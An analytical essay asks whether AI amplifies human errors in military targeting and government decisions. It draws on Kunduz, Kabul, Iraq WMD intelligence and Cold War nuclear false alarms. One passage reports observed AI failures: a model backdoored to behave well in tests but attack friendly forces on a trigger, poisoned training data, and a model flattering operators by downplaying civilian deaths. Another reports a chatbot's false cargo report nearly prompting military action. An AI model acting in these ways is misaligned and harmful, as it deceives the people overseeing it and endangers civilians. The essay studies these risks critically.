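# Does AI amplify the human causes of war and government failure?

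## What it means for AI to amplify a human failure

Artificial intelligence (AI) *amplifies* a human failure if the failure would exist anyway and AI increases the harm it does. Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, propose targets, plan strikes and guide weapons. Government agencies use automated systems to decide who owes a debt or qualifies for a benefit. People made grave errors at all of these tasks without such help. Soldiers bombed the wrong building, governments went to war on bad information, and officials ran welfare schemes that punished innocent people. The dispute is over how the software affects such errors.

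The dispute sharpened in 2026, when the US military reportedly used AI on a large scale to select targets in its war with Iran. After a missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, investigators found that someone had missed an analyst's note and that computer systems had not exchanged information, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Missing a note is an old kind of failure, and it is harder to establish whether the software around it made things worse.

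### From information to the use of force

A decision to use force involves roughly six steps. Soldiers and agencies collect information, such as satellite images, intercepted calls and drone video. Analysts identify what the information shows, such as a missile depot or a warehouse. Others review that judgement, which includes *target vetting*, or checking that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. A commander approves the attack, usually with a lawyer's advice. A crew or a weapon carries it out. Analysts then assess the result, and their findings inform the next decision.

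Military doctrine divides the sequence differently. A US Joint Chiefs of Staff guide for students of targeting has six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, the mission itself and a final assessment. For targets that appear at short notice, the US doctrine *JP 3-60* (2018) has a faster procedure: find, fix, track, target, engage. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), Italy places positive identification of such a target in the "fix" step. Tracking, the choice of weapon and the shot come afterwards, so a mistaken identification carries through to the end unless someone rechecks it.

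AI can now be used at nearly every step. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an illustrative case. Analysts ask a system to find targets in an area. It combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts from nearby civilians, and returns a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of the civilian harm each strike would cause. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only the forces already in place, and the revised plan involves a bomb with a larger blast. The commander and a military lawyer must then weigh the target's escape against the added risk to civilians.

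People still decide in this story, but software has ranked the targets, estimated the harm and narrowed the weapons before the commander chooses. The check may also be less independent than it looks. If the target's place on the list and the estimate of civilian harm both come from the same outdated record, comparing them will not expose the mistake. It therefore helps to reserve the term *human control* for a person's real ability to understand, judge and stop a use of force, rather than for formal approval.

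International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to the whole sequence but most directly to checking and approval. Attackers have three main duties under it. *Distinction* requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids attacks that they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions* require them to do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians. Because proportionality depends on what an attacker expects, a commander who reasonably relies on a bad estimate can kill many civilians without breaking that rule.

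### Advisers and weapons

An *AI decision-support system* is software that analyses information and recommends targets or courses of action to a person who formally makes the decision. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), accepts that these systems do not "make" decisions but finds that they often influence them significantly. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC said militaries should use them only to support human decision-making, never to hinder or replace it.

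An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human approval. States have argued about such weapons at the UN for more than a decade, while decision-support systems have had less attention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) places the weapons in the phase where a force carries out its mission and the support systems across several phases of the targeting cycle, though it allows that the line can blur in practice. The two also differ in how their errors cause harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a peaceful gathering for a temporary command post, it attacks the gathering. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person has to act on the recommendation before anyone is harmed, so *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*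 (ICRC, 2025) treats the harm as indirect.

A *large language model*, or language model for short, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers, advises or acts by producing text. Chatbots are the most familiar form. A language model can be part of a decision-support system, or a staff officer can consult one alone, in which case others may not know that a machine contributed to the work.

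*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues for judging military uses of AI one by one. It distinguishes between systems that process intelligence, systems that recommend targets, and weapons that choose targets themselves. It also separates out "last mile targeting", in which software takes over a weapon's final approach, for instance after the link to the operator fails. We can often learn little about one of these uses from a finding about another.

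### New failures, amplified failures and corrected failures

People who argue about military AI tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

One view is that AI creates failures that did not exist before. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several that researchers have observed in experiments with advanced models. An adversary can corrupt the data a model learns from. Someone can tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but attacks friendly forces when a particular trigger appears. A model can also give its operators the answers they want, for example by playing down likely civilian deaths. It is debatable how new these failures are, since armies fooled human analysts with decoys long before anyone could feed false sensor data to a computer, and subordinates have long flattered their commanders.

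To say that AI amplifies a human failure is to say that the problem lies mainly with people. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks come from how people use and over-rely on the technology, not from the technology itself. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who also worry about the technology, describe the same mechanism, in which operators accept output that fits what they already believed, hand over more of their reasoning, and gradually lose the skill to make assessments unaided.

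Some argue that AI corrects human failures. Software does not tire or panic, and it can search more images than any team of analysts, so it might notice a family in a courtyard that an exhausted officer overlooks. *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023), written for the ICRC, critically examines this claim, considering civilian harm and the faster tempo that these tools often bring.

All three compare what people did with what they would have done without the machine, which is easy to forget when a case is striking. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes one such case from the spring of 2026, when a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered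 US military action against Chinese ship* relays the details from CNN's sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and, according to two sources, armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the intelligence more closely and found the error.

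It is unclear whether AI amplified a human failure here or introduced a new one. Language models are known for producing fluent falsehoods, but human analysts also misread evidence, and the report got a long way through a wartime bureaucracy before anyone tested it, which is an ordinary human failure. The second use of AI probably made matters worse by making a chatbot's guess look like a vetted product. Other people caught the mistake, but late. To classify the episode properly, we would need to know how often analysts without a chatbot misjudge a cargo and how often their superiors notice. We can't estimate either rate from anonymous recollections of one incident, on which the Pentagon did not comment.

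### A simple model of harm

Several things change at once when a military or an agency adopts AI, and a rough formula keeps them apart:

H = N × e × (1 − c) × s

H is the expected harm from errors. N is the number of decisions, e is the share that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that someone catches in time, and s is the average harm from an uncaught error.

This example uses invented numbers and holds s constant. A staff working without AI makes 100 decisions, gets 5% wrong and catches 80% of the errors, so one of its five errors gets through. With AI, the staff makes 1,000 decisions and gets only 3% wrong, but it catches only half of the errors, so 15 of its 30 errors get through. The harm is fifteen times greater even though the error rate is lower.

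The fifteen breaks down into its parts. Ten times as many decisions multiplies the harm by 10. The better error rate multiplies it by 0.6. The share of errors that slip through rises from 20% to 50%, which multiplies it by 2.5. Changing one part at a time shows where the trouble comes from:

| Invented case | Decisions | Wrong | Caught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 100 | 5% | 80% | 1 |
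| With AI, same number, same checking | 100 | 3% | 80% | 0.6 |
| With AI, more decisions, same checking | 1,000 | 3% | 80% | 6 |
| With AI, more decisions, weaker checking | 1,000 | 3% | 50% | 15 |

Advocates of military AI have in mind the case in the second row, and the arithmetic doesn't rule it out. But to get back to a single uncaught error in 1,000 decisions, the staff would have to catch about 97% of the mistakes.

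There are reasons to expect reviewers to get worse at catching mistakes instead. One is lack of time. If reviewers have 50 working hours in total, they can give 100 proposals half an hour each, but 1,000 proposals only three minutes each. Another is *automation bias*, accepting a machine's output when other available evidence should have led to doubt. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control a system. People can also show *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite research in which people grew more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. An averse officer may stop some of the machine's mistakes, but will also replace good advice with worse human judgement. The formula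 cannot show which tendency is stronger in practice, so that has to be studied in real headquarters.

The three claims correspond fairly well to changes in these variables. A new kind of failure raises e, and may also lower c if reviewers don't know to look for it. Amplification mainly changes N and c. Correction lowers e, raises c, or lowers s, for instance when software proposes a smaller bomb.

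The comparison of 1 with 15 assumes that the government would not have made the extra 900 decisions without AI. Suppose it would have ordered all 1,000 strikes anyway, and that its overworked staff, still wrong 5% of the time, would have caught only half of the errors. People alone would then have left 25 errors uncaught, so the machine's 15 would be an improvement. The same software can therefore increase or reduce uncaught errors, depending on how many strikes the military would have carried out without it, and in a real war that number is usually a guess.

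The formula also leaves out any good that correct decisions do and any civilians who die in attacks that nobody regards as mistaken. Because it gives an average, it also hides how errors can cluster. One outdated database can put dozens of wrong targets on a single morning's list, whereas separate human mistakes would more likely have been spread over months.

### When the other side responds

The model's largest gap is that it treats the harm from each error as fixed, when in a conflict one side's act changes what the other side does next. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, defines *escalation* as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because the threshold depends on what participants perceive, one side can cross it without realizing. In 1995, NATO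 planners chose cruise missiles for a strike in Bosnia purely because the missiles suited the task, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

The monograph sorts escalation by what the actor intended:

- *Deliberate* escalation is intentional. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War in the hope of strangling the British economy.
- *Inadvertent* escalation happens when an intended act crosses a line that the actor did not see. UN forces advanced through North Korea in 1950, and China, whose warnings Washington had not understood, entered the war.
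- *Accidental* escalation follows from an act that nobody intended. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

In the London case, the formula leaves out most of the harm, which came through other people's deliberate replies. The stray bombs alone were a small error with a small s.

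The categories can also mix. When a government deliberately escalates because of a false report, the escalation resembles an accident, since the government is responding to an event that never happened. In August 1964 two American destroyers spent hours defending themselves against North Vietnamese attacks that were not happening, and the United States launched air strikes in response. Boarding the Chinese ship in 2026 would have belonged to the same mixed type, except that the misreading would have come from a chatbot instead of the ships' crews.

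Analysts disagree about how much weight to give such chains. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that provocative incidents can worsen a crisis but that inadvertent wars, meaning those that break out without policymakers' authorization, are rare (CNAS 2024). The RAND examples from 1940 and 1950 are consistent with that view, since both widened wars already under way. But authorization is a weak safeguard against bad information, which American leaders relied on when they authorized the strikes of 1964.

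## Mistaken strikes and wars caused by people: Kunduz, Kabul and Iraq

To tell whether AI makes human failures worse, we need to know how people fail without it. American investigators examined two mistaken air strikes in Afghanistan, one on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and one on an aid worker's car in Kabul in 2021. American and British inquiries examined the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, on which both governments based their decision to go to war in 2003. None of the investigators blamed an AI system.

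### The hospital in Kunduz

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz for about half an hour, killing at least 42 people (Crootof, 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*). Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, had given its coordinates to the US military days earlier, and the hospital was on the military's no-strike list. General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, explained what had gone wrong in November 2015, and US Central Command released its investigation in April 2016.

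The gunship's crew were looking for a different building, a compound of the Afghan intelligence service that the Taliban had captured. They had taken off early to answer a call for help, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. The aircraft's data link then failed, so headquarters could neither send the list nor watch the gunship's video. The crew thought someone had fired a missile at them and moved to a wider orbit. When they entered the compound's coordinates from that distance, the aiming system pointed at an open field. They searched nearby for a building that matched the description they had heard over the radio, and settled on the hospital.

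When the gunship moved back in, the aiming system pointed at the right compound. The crew kept the hospital as their target, although they saw no hostile activity there. They had some reason to trust their eyes over the system, which had just pointed them to a field.

Headquarters had one more chance to stop the attack about a minute before the gunship fired, when the crew sent the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. Headquarters staff had the no-strike list, but nobody noticed that the coordinates were the hospital's. MSF phoned the military during the attack, but by the time headquarters understood the mistake, the gunship had already stopped firing.

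Central Command blamed human error, compounded by process and equipment failures. It disciplined 16 people but accused nobody of war crimes, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. MSF wanted an independent inquiry instead of the military investigating itself. The check that failed at headquarters was a comparison of two sets of numbers, which an ordinary database could have done without AI.

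### The car in Kabul

In Kabul the military had more time to observe its target. On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans at the airport, and US forces expected another attack. Three days later they followed a white Toyota for eight hours and destroyed it with a drone strike. The strike killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, at first called the strike "righteous", according to Human Rights Watch's *When Targeted Killings Become Tragic Mistakes* (2021). The Pentagon admitted the mistake only after newspapers raised questions.

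The team misread Ahmadi's errands that day. Verdict's *A Tragic Mistake* (2021) recounts that he and a colleague filled water jugs because his neighbourhood was short of water. The military took the jugs for explosives. Ahmadi also visited the office of an aid organization funded by the US government. Larry Lewis, an analyst who has advised the US military on civilian harm, argues in Just Security's *Hidden Negligence* that this office should have been in the military's systems for protecting humanitarian sites. The team gave weight to a stop at a place it associated with the threat, but apparently didn't consult information that could have shown Ahmadi was a civilian.

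Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike. According to a summary by CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war, he found no wrongdoing or negligence, but found confirmation bias, communication breakdowns and errors of execution. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. Once the team believed that Ahmadi was a bomber, they mistook jugs for bombs. Said also blamed this bias for the claim, made after the strike, that further explosions had proved there was a bomb in the car.

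Several checks failed just before the strike. The strike cell, the remote operations centre that ran the attack, did not tell others it was about to fire. According to Said, a warning might have led someone to add context and perhaps delay the strike for a few minutes. Lewis cites reporting that the CIA was also watching and saw the children, but could not reach the drone operators in time. The children were apparently outside the frame of the drone's video. Lewis had seen this problem years earlier in Afghanistan, where operators learned to zoom out just before firing, but the military did not retain that lesson.

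Said also concluded that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake, as Marguiles (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, had denied that the strike was rushed, but Said found that the timeline made careful analysis difficult, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

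Ahmadi's employer did not accept the official finding of an honest mistake. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams (2021), its president said the inspector general had found that "there was a mistake but no one acted wrongly", and he wondered how that could be. Each person may have acted acceptably within a procedure that was bad at finding errors. Or the military may have set its standard of care too low, which is roughly Lewis's view.

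### The belief in Iraqi weapons

A government can make a similar mistake even when far more people are involved and they have months to think. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found only a small number of old chemical munitions and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991.

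The Senate Intelligence Committee (2004) and a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb (2005) examined how US intelligence agencies went wrong. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories depended heavily on an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up. German intelligence handled him, and the CIA had not questioned him directly. The CIA also believed that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were parts for uranium centrifuges, although experts at the Department of Energy doubted it. The Senate committee described "layering", in which analysts built new assessments on old ones without carrying over the original uncertainties. Analysts also tended to explain missing evidence as Iraqi concealment, so its absence did little to change their minds.

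Iraq resembles Kabul only in part, because politicians wanted something from the intelligence. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgements, but it was not authorized to examine how policymakers used them. In 2008 the Senate committee reported that Bush administration officials had made claims about Iraq's ties to al-Qaeda that the intelligence did not support. The British inquiry under John Chilcot (2016) found that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. Better analysis does less to restrain leaders who use bad information to make their case than leaders who are misled by it.

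The standard account of how people make such errors in good faith is *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) by the political scientist Robert Jervis. People fit new information to what they already believe, and this protects false beliefs. Jervis thought they often have good reason to do it, since a scientist who dropped a theory after every odd reading would make no progress.

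Jervis also described errors specific to dealing with opponents. Leaders tend to see the other side as more unified and calculating than it is, so they mistake confusion for a plan. They also assume that the other side knows they mean no harm, so they read its defensive preparations as aggression. When both sides do this, each takes the other's precautions as proof of hostility, and the conflict escalates. But Jervis did not think leaders should always doubt the threat, because some opponents really are aggressive and concessions encourage them.

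Jervis wrote about Iraq again in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). Saddam Hussein had reasons to keep Iran guessing about his weapons, and American analysts did not take those reasons seriously enough. Jervis argued that careful analysts should have been much less certain, but would probably still have thought Iraq had active weapons programmes, because that was the most plausible reading of the evidence they had. This is a reason to doubt that software would have got Iraq right. A good system might have flagged how much the assessment depended on Curveball, but it would have worked from the same reports.

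### How often people attack the wrong target

We can't judge how common such errors are from cases that people remember because they went badly wrong. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) reports that CNA, a research organization that works for the US military, had analysed about 2,000 incidents from several wars, including those in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. The finding that *misidentification* (attacking civilians in the belief that they are legitimate targets) accounted for about half of civilian harm comes from Afghanistan alone. People usually combine the two and attribute the "about half" figure to a study of more than 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan.

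It appears to come from the Joint Civilian Casualty Study by Lewis and Sarah Sewall of Harvard, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010). A core team of four analysed military data, made two trips to Afghanistan and interviewed commanders, Afghan officials and aid groups. They counted civilians whom coalition forces had killed or wounded, and warned that some data was of mixed quality and some did not exist. Lewis summarized the lessons in a 2013 paper with the same main title, from Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis. There he cites the 2010 study for the claim that misidentification was the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and notes that reliable counts began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war.

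Later versions differ in what they count. CNA (2018) attributes about half of US-caused casualties in Afghanistan to misidentification, while Lewis's article for Just Security attributes half of all incidents to it. Suppose one bomb hits its target but also kills 20 bystanders, and a sniper elsewhere kills a farmer he mistook for a fighter. Misidentification then accounts for half of the incidents but only one of the 21 civilian deaths. Lewis wrote or co-wrote all of these papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

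The best outside comparison is Khan's (2021) New York Times investigation of a different air war, in Iraq and Syria. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* analysed 1,311 military assessments of reported civilian casualties. The military had accepted 216 of the reports as credible. The newspaper also visited about a hundred of the sites.

| Source | War | What they counted | Share involving misidentification |
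|---|---|---|---|
| CNA | Afghanistan | US-caused casualties | about half |
| Just Security | Afghanistan | incidents | half |
| Pentagon files in Khan | Iraq and Syria | cases | 4% |
| Site visits in Khan | mainly Iraq and Syria | incidents | 17% |
| Site visits in Khan | mainly Iraq and Syria | deaths and injuries | nearly a third |

Part of the spread may be real, because troops on the ground in Afghanistan often fired at people who seemed to threaten them, which was less common in an air campaign. But the gap between 4% and 17% suggests that the military overlooks many of its own misidentifications. Lewis and a colleague predicted this in 2018, reasoning that with few troops on the ground, nobody would go to see who had died.

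None of these figures measures human error as a whole. Most of the bystander deaths that Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed were also mistakes, because the attackers had not expected civilians to be there. The figures also don't cover everyone who killed civilians in Afghanistan. Insurgents caused over 80% of the casualties, according to research cited in *Recounting the Dead*.

In one case described by CNA, a Predator drone followed three vehicles in Uruzgan province for hours in February 2010. Trained imagery analysts saw children and told the drone crew. The crew gave a more threatening picture to the American team on the ground, which never learned about the children, and helicopters attacked the vehicles. There were 23 civilian casualties. As at Kunduz, the military already had information that could have prevented them.

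### Do people cause the harm?

One conclusion drawn from this record is that people cause the harm and their tools are secondary, which is the causal version of the human-factors argument. The cases mostly support the first claim. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) quotes the view that such incidents are "almost always an intelligence assessment problem" and never a matter of picking the wrong weapon.

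Tools can still affect how much harm people's mistakes cause. In an assessment of air strikes in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, Lewis found drones ten times more likely than manned aircraft to cause civilian harm. People made mistakes with both, but drone operations involve complicated chains of command, and often someone knew a fact that would have stopped the attack but didn't get it to the person approving it. Drones and manned aircraft may also have flown different missions, so the tenfold gap doesn't reliably measure how much harm the drones themselves added.

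Tools also affect how many attacks an army makes. Lewis told Khan that the US military had used its precision weapons to make attacks it could not have made before, such as strikes in city streets, rather than to lower the risk to civilians. Even a very accurate missile does not protect the people in a house if the intelligence about the house is wrong.

If a new tool predictably disrupts communication until its users learn to compensate, it adds to the harm in the meantime. A defender of the causal version can say, with some justification, that the aircraft were never the problem because the failures lay in how people shared information. CNA's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* reports that the United States got better at avoiding civilian casualties in its drone strikes there over several years, so the same kind of tool can do less harm when people use it more carefully. But that improvement does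 not undo the harm the tool added while people were still learning to use it.

### Could a machine do better than a soldier?

The comparative version of the argument accepts that people fail and proposes machines as the remedy. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that armed robots might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire while a target is uncertain. Fear, anger and the desire for revenge would not influence it. It could also combine more sensor data than a person can, and report crimes that comrades might hide. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a software component that checks each proposed attack against the law of war and blocks any that would break it. As a human baseline, he cited a US Army survey in which about a tenth of the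 troops questioned in Iraq admitted to mistreating civilians.

Some of the Afghan evidence supports him. Troops often misidentified people in self-defence, when they mistook someone's behaviour for a threat. In May 2011 American soldiers in Kunar province, whom insurgents had attacked every day for a week, saw figures digging on a ridge and what looked like a weapon. The soldiers killed a girl and wounded four other young people who had been cutting grass with sickles. A robot could have waited, because it would have had no life to protect.

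Kabul fits Arkin's account less well. The team fired to protect other people, and a machine with the same orders would have had the same deadline. An ethical governor can enforce the rule against attacking civilians only if something has identified them as civilians, and everyone had classified Ahmadi as a bomber. Human Rights Watch also objected in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that emotions restrain soldiers too, and that a machine without compassion lacks one safeguard against killing.

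Arkin's defenders answer that critics hold machines to the standard of an ideal soldier who has never existed. That is fair, and the dispute is therefore about how weapons perform in the field. CNA suggests comparing how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people. If autonomous weapons did so less often, using them might count as a precaution under the law of war. The comparison would have to cover similar missions, and armies would have to count their own mistakes far better than they did in Iraq and Syria. A low error rate would not settle who would answer for an autonomous weapon's mistakes.

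Lewis and Ilachinski make a more modest proposal: software acts as an extra check, and a person still decides. It could warn that someone has walked into the target area, that the car on the screen is no longer the car the team was following, or that a roof carries a red cross. They think such tools could have helped in Kabul. Australian forces have tested in field experiments whether software can recognize protected symbols, but these ideas mostly have no combat record. Lewis and Ilachinski also say they see no militaries seeking to field equipment because it helps protect civilians.

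### Repairing the process first

Crootof argues that the Pentagon should overhaul how it selects targets, and that blaming AI would distract from this. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) suggests the Air Force's safety investigations as a model. They punish nobody, and their results go straight into preparations for the next mission.

There is evidence that reforms can reduce civilian harm. Coalition forces in Afghanistan began to track it systematically and changed their rules for air strikes and checkpoints. Lewis and Ilachinski report that harm fell by 20% within a year and kept falling. Other changes in the war may explain part of the decline, but harm per operation also fell where analysts could measure it, and Lewis found no sign that the reforms made missions less effective. Some changes backfired. Forces stopped firing warning shots after a few had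 hurt civilians, and harm then rose overall because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn drivers.

These fixes have been harder to maintain. The Pentagon disbanded the working group behind many of them once casualties in Afghanistan had dropped. It began a new effort in 2022, with a new action plan and about 166 staff, but according to Crootof, the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since scrapped that effort too.

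General McKenzie and the head of Special Operations Command denied that systemic issues caused these incidents and said they went to elaborate lengths to protect civilians, according to PBS's *How Negligence, Systemic Issues Lead to Civilian Casualties From U.S. Airstrikes*. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* adds that critics who study only failed operations lose their sense of scale and understate the problem of enemies who hide among civilians. The point about scale is a good one, because a count of incidents means little without the number of attacks that went right. But it doesn't answer Lewis's narrower complaint that forces solved particular problems, such as the drone's narrow view, and then let them return.

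The institutional version is also compatible with amplification. Crootof writes that AI can magnify old sources of error and spread bad results with unprecedented speed, and she applies her argument to Minab, where AI's role is still disputed. An army that adds a faster way of finding targets to a flawed process will probably make the old mistakes more often. So people who want the process fixed first have reason to care when the tool arrives. Defenders of early adoption can reply that delay also kills people, if software could already be catching errors that tired people miss. That is a reasonable argument for software that checks targets, but a much weaker one for software that mainly finds more of them.

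## Nuclear false alarms from 1979 to 1983 and automation in nuclear command

At Kunduz and Kabul, people made the mistakes and then missed their chances to catch them. Between 1979 and 1983, by contrast, American and Soviet missile-warning computers showed nuclear attacks that were not happening, and each time people recognized the error before anyone launched a weapon. These computers did not use AI as we now understand it, but they did a job that militaries may give to AI, turning sensor data into warnings for commanders who had minutes to respond.

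The American system used satellites to detect the heat of a rocket engine and ground radars to track the missile itself some minutes later. A natural heat source that causes a false alarm from a satellite should not also cause one from a radar. The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US-Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Both also received some sensor data directly. A missile from Soviet territory would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take far less.

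Officers assessed a warning in up to three stages. Duty officers first held a missile display conference. If they could not rule out a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders. The third stage, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater.

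### November 1979: test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that earlier false warnings had looked odd, but this one had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It looked realistic because it was a simulation of such a strike, designed for testing software, that had somehow reached the live displays.

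Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response to the alarm in a memorandum to President Jimmy Carter, which is attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that the sensors did not support the warning. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, a threat assessment conference concluded that there was no attack.

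By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Brown wrote that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown had better access to the records, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

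Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a history based on declassified documents, calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and that the cause might be human error, computer error or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but officials refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

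### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, and the count soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines so they could escape if the attack was real. NORAD said by telephone that it saw nothing. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles six minutes after the first alarm, and at twelve minutes the Pentagon's screens showed 200, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

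The officers disbelieved the alarm because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. The episode lasted about half an hour.

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other headquarters to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some zeros with 2s at random, so "000" could become "002" or "200". NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see the false warnings they were sending.

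The same fault had shown SAC 2,020 missiles for only six seconds on 28 May, and nobody acted on it. The fault returned on 6 June while engineers were trying to reproduce it. A software fix from a few days earlier failed to stop the false data, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

Procedures also continued after people had found the mistake. On 3 June, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

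One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA, recounts that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at 3 a.m. reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when a third call reported that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 history dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began shortly before 3 a.m. in Washington.

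Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because starting bomber engines is many steps from ordering an attack. But GAO testified in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". If Gates's story is right, it partly supports GAO's concern, because the president was about to be brought in by phone before the formal procedure had reached that stage.

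### September 1983: five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the bunker outside Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. According to RFE/RL, his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. He had minutes to decide, and he judged it a false alarm.

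According to Physics Today, Petrov later said his main reason was that the United States would have begun a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system. Ground radar showed nothing unusual, but it could not have detected incoming missiles until some minutes later, so at first this was weak evidence. The satellite had apparently registered sunlight as missile launches, according to bad.technology's *The Petrov Incident*.

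Petrov was right, but on weaker evidence than the Americans had. His main argument depended on the belief that an American attack would be a huge barrage, yet Soviet leaders feared a sudden strike aimed at the leadership, which might not have needed one. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that people credit his decision with preventing a retaliatory attack. It is hard to know whether it did, because his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

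### The human causes of machine errors

Brown took comfort from the 1979 alarm because people could override the computer's mistake. But people had also caused much of the trouble. They tested software on a live warning system after refusing to pay for a separate test system, and they designed a routine line check that a single bad chip could turn into an attack warning.

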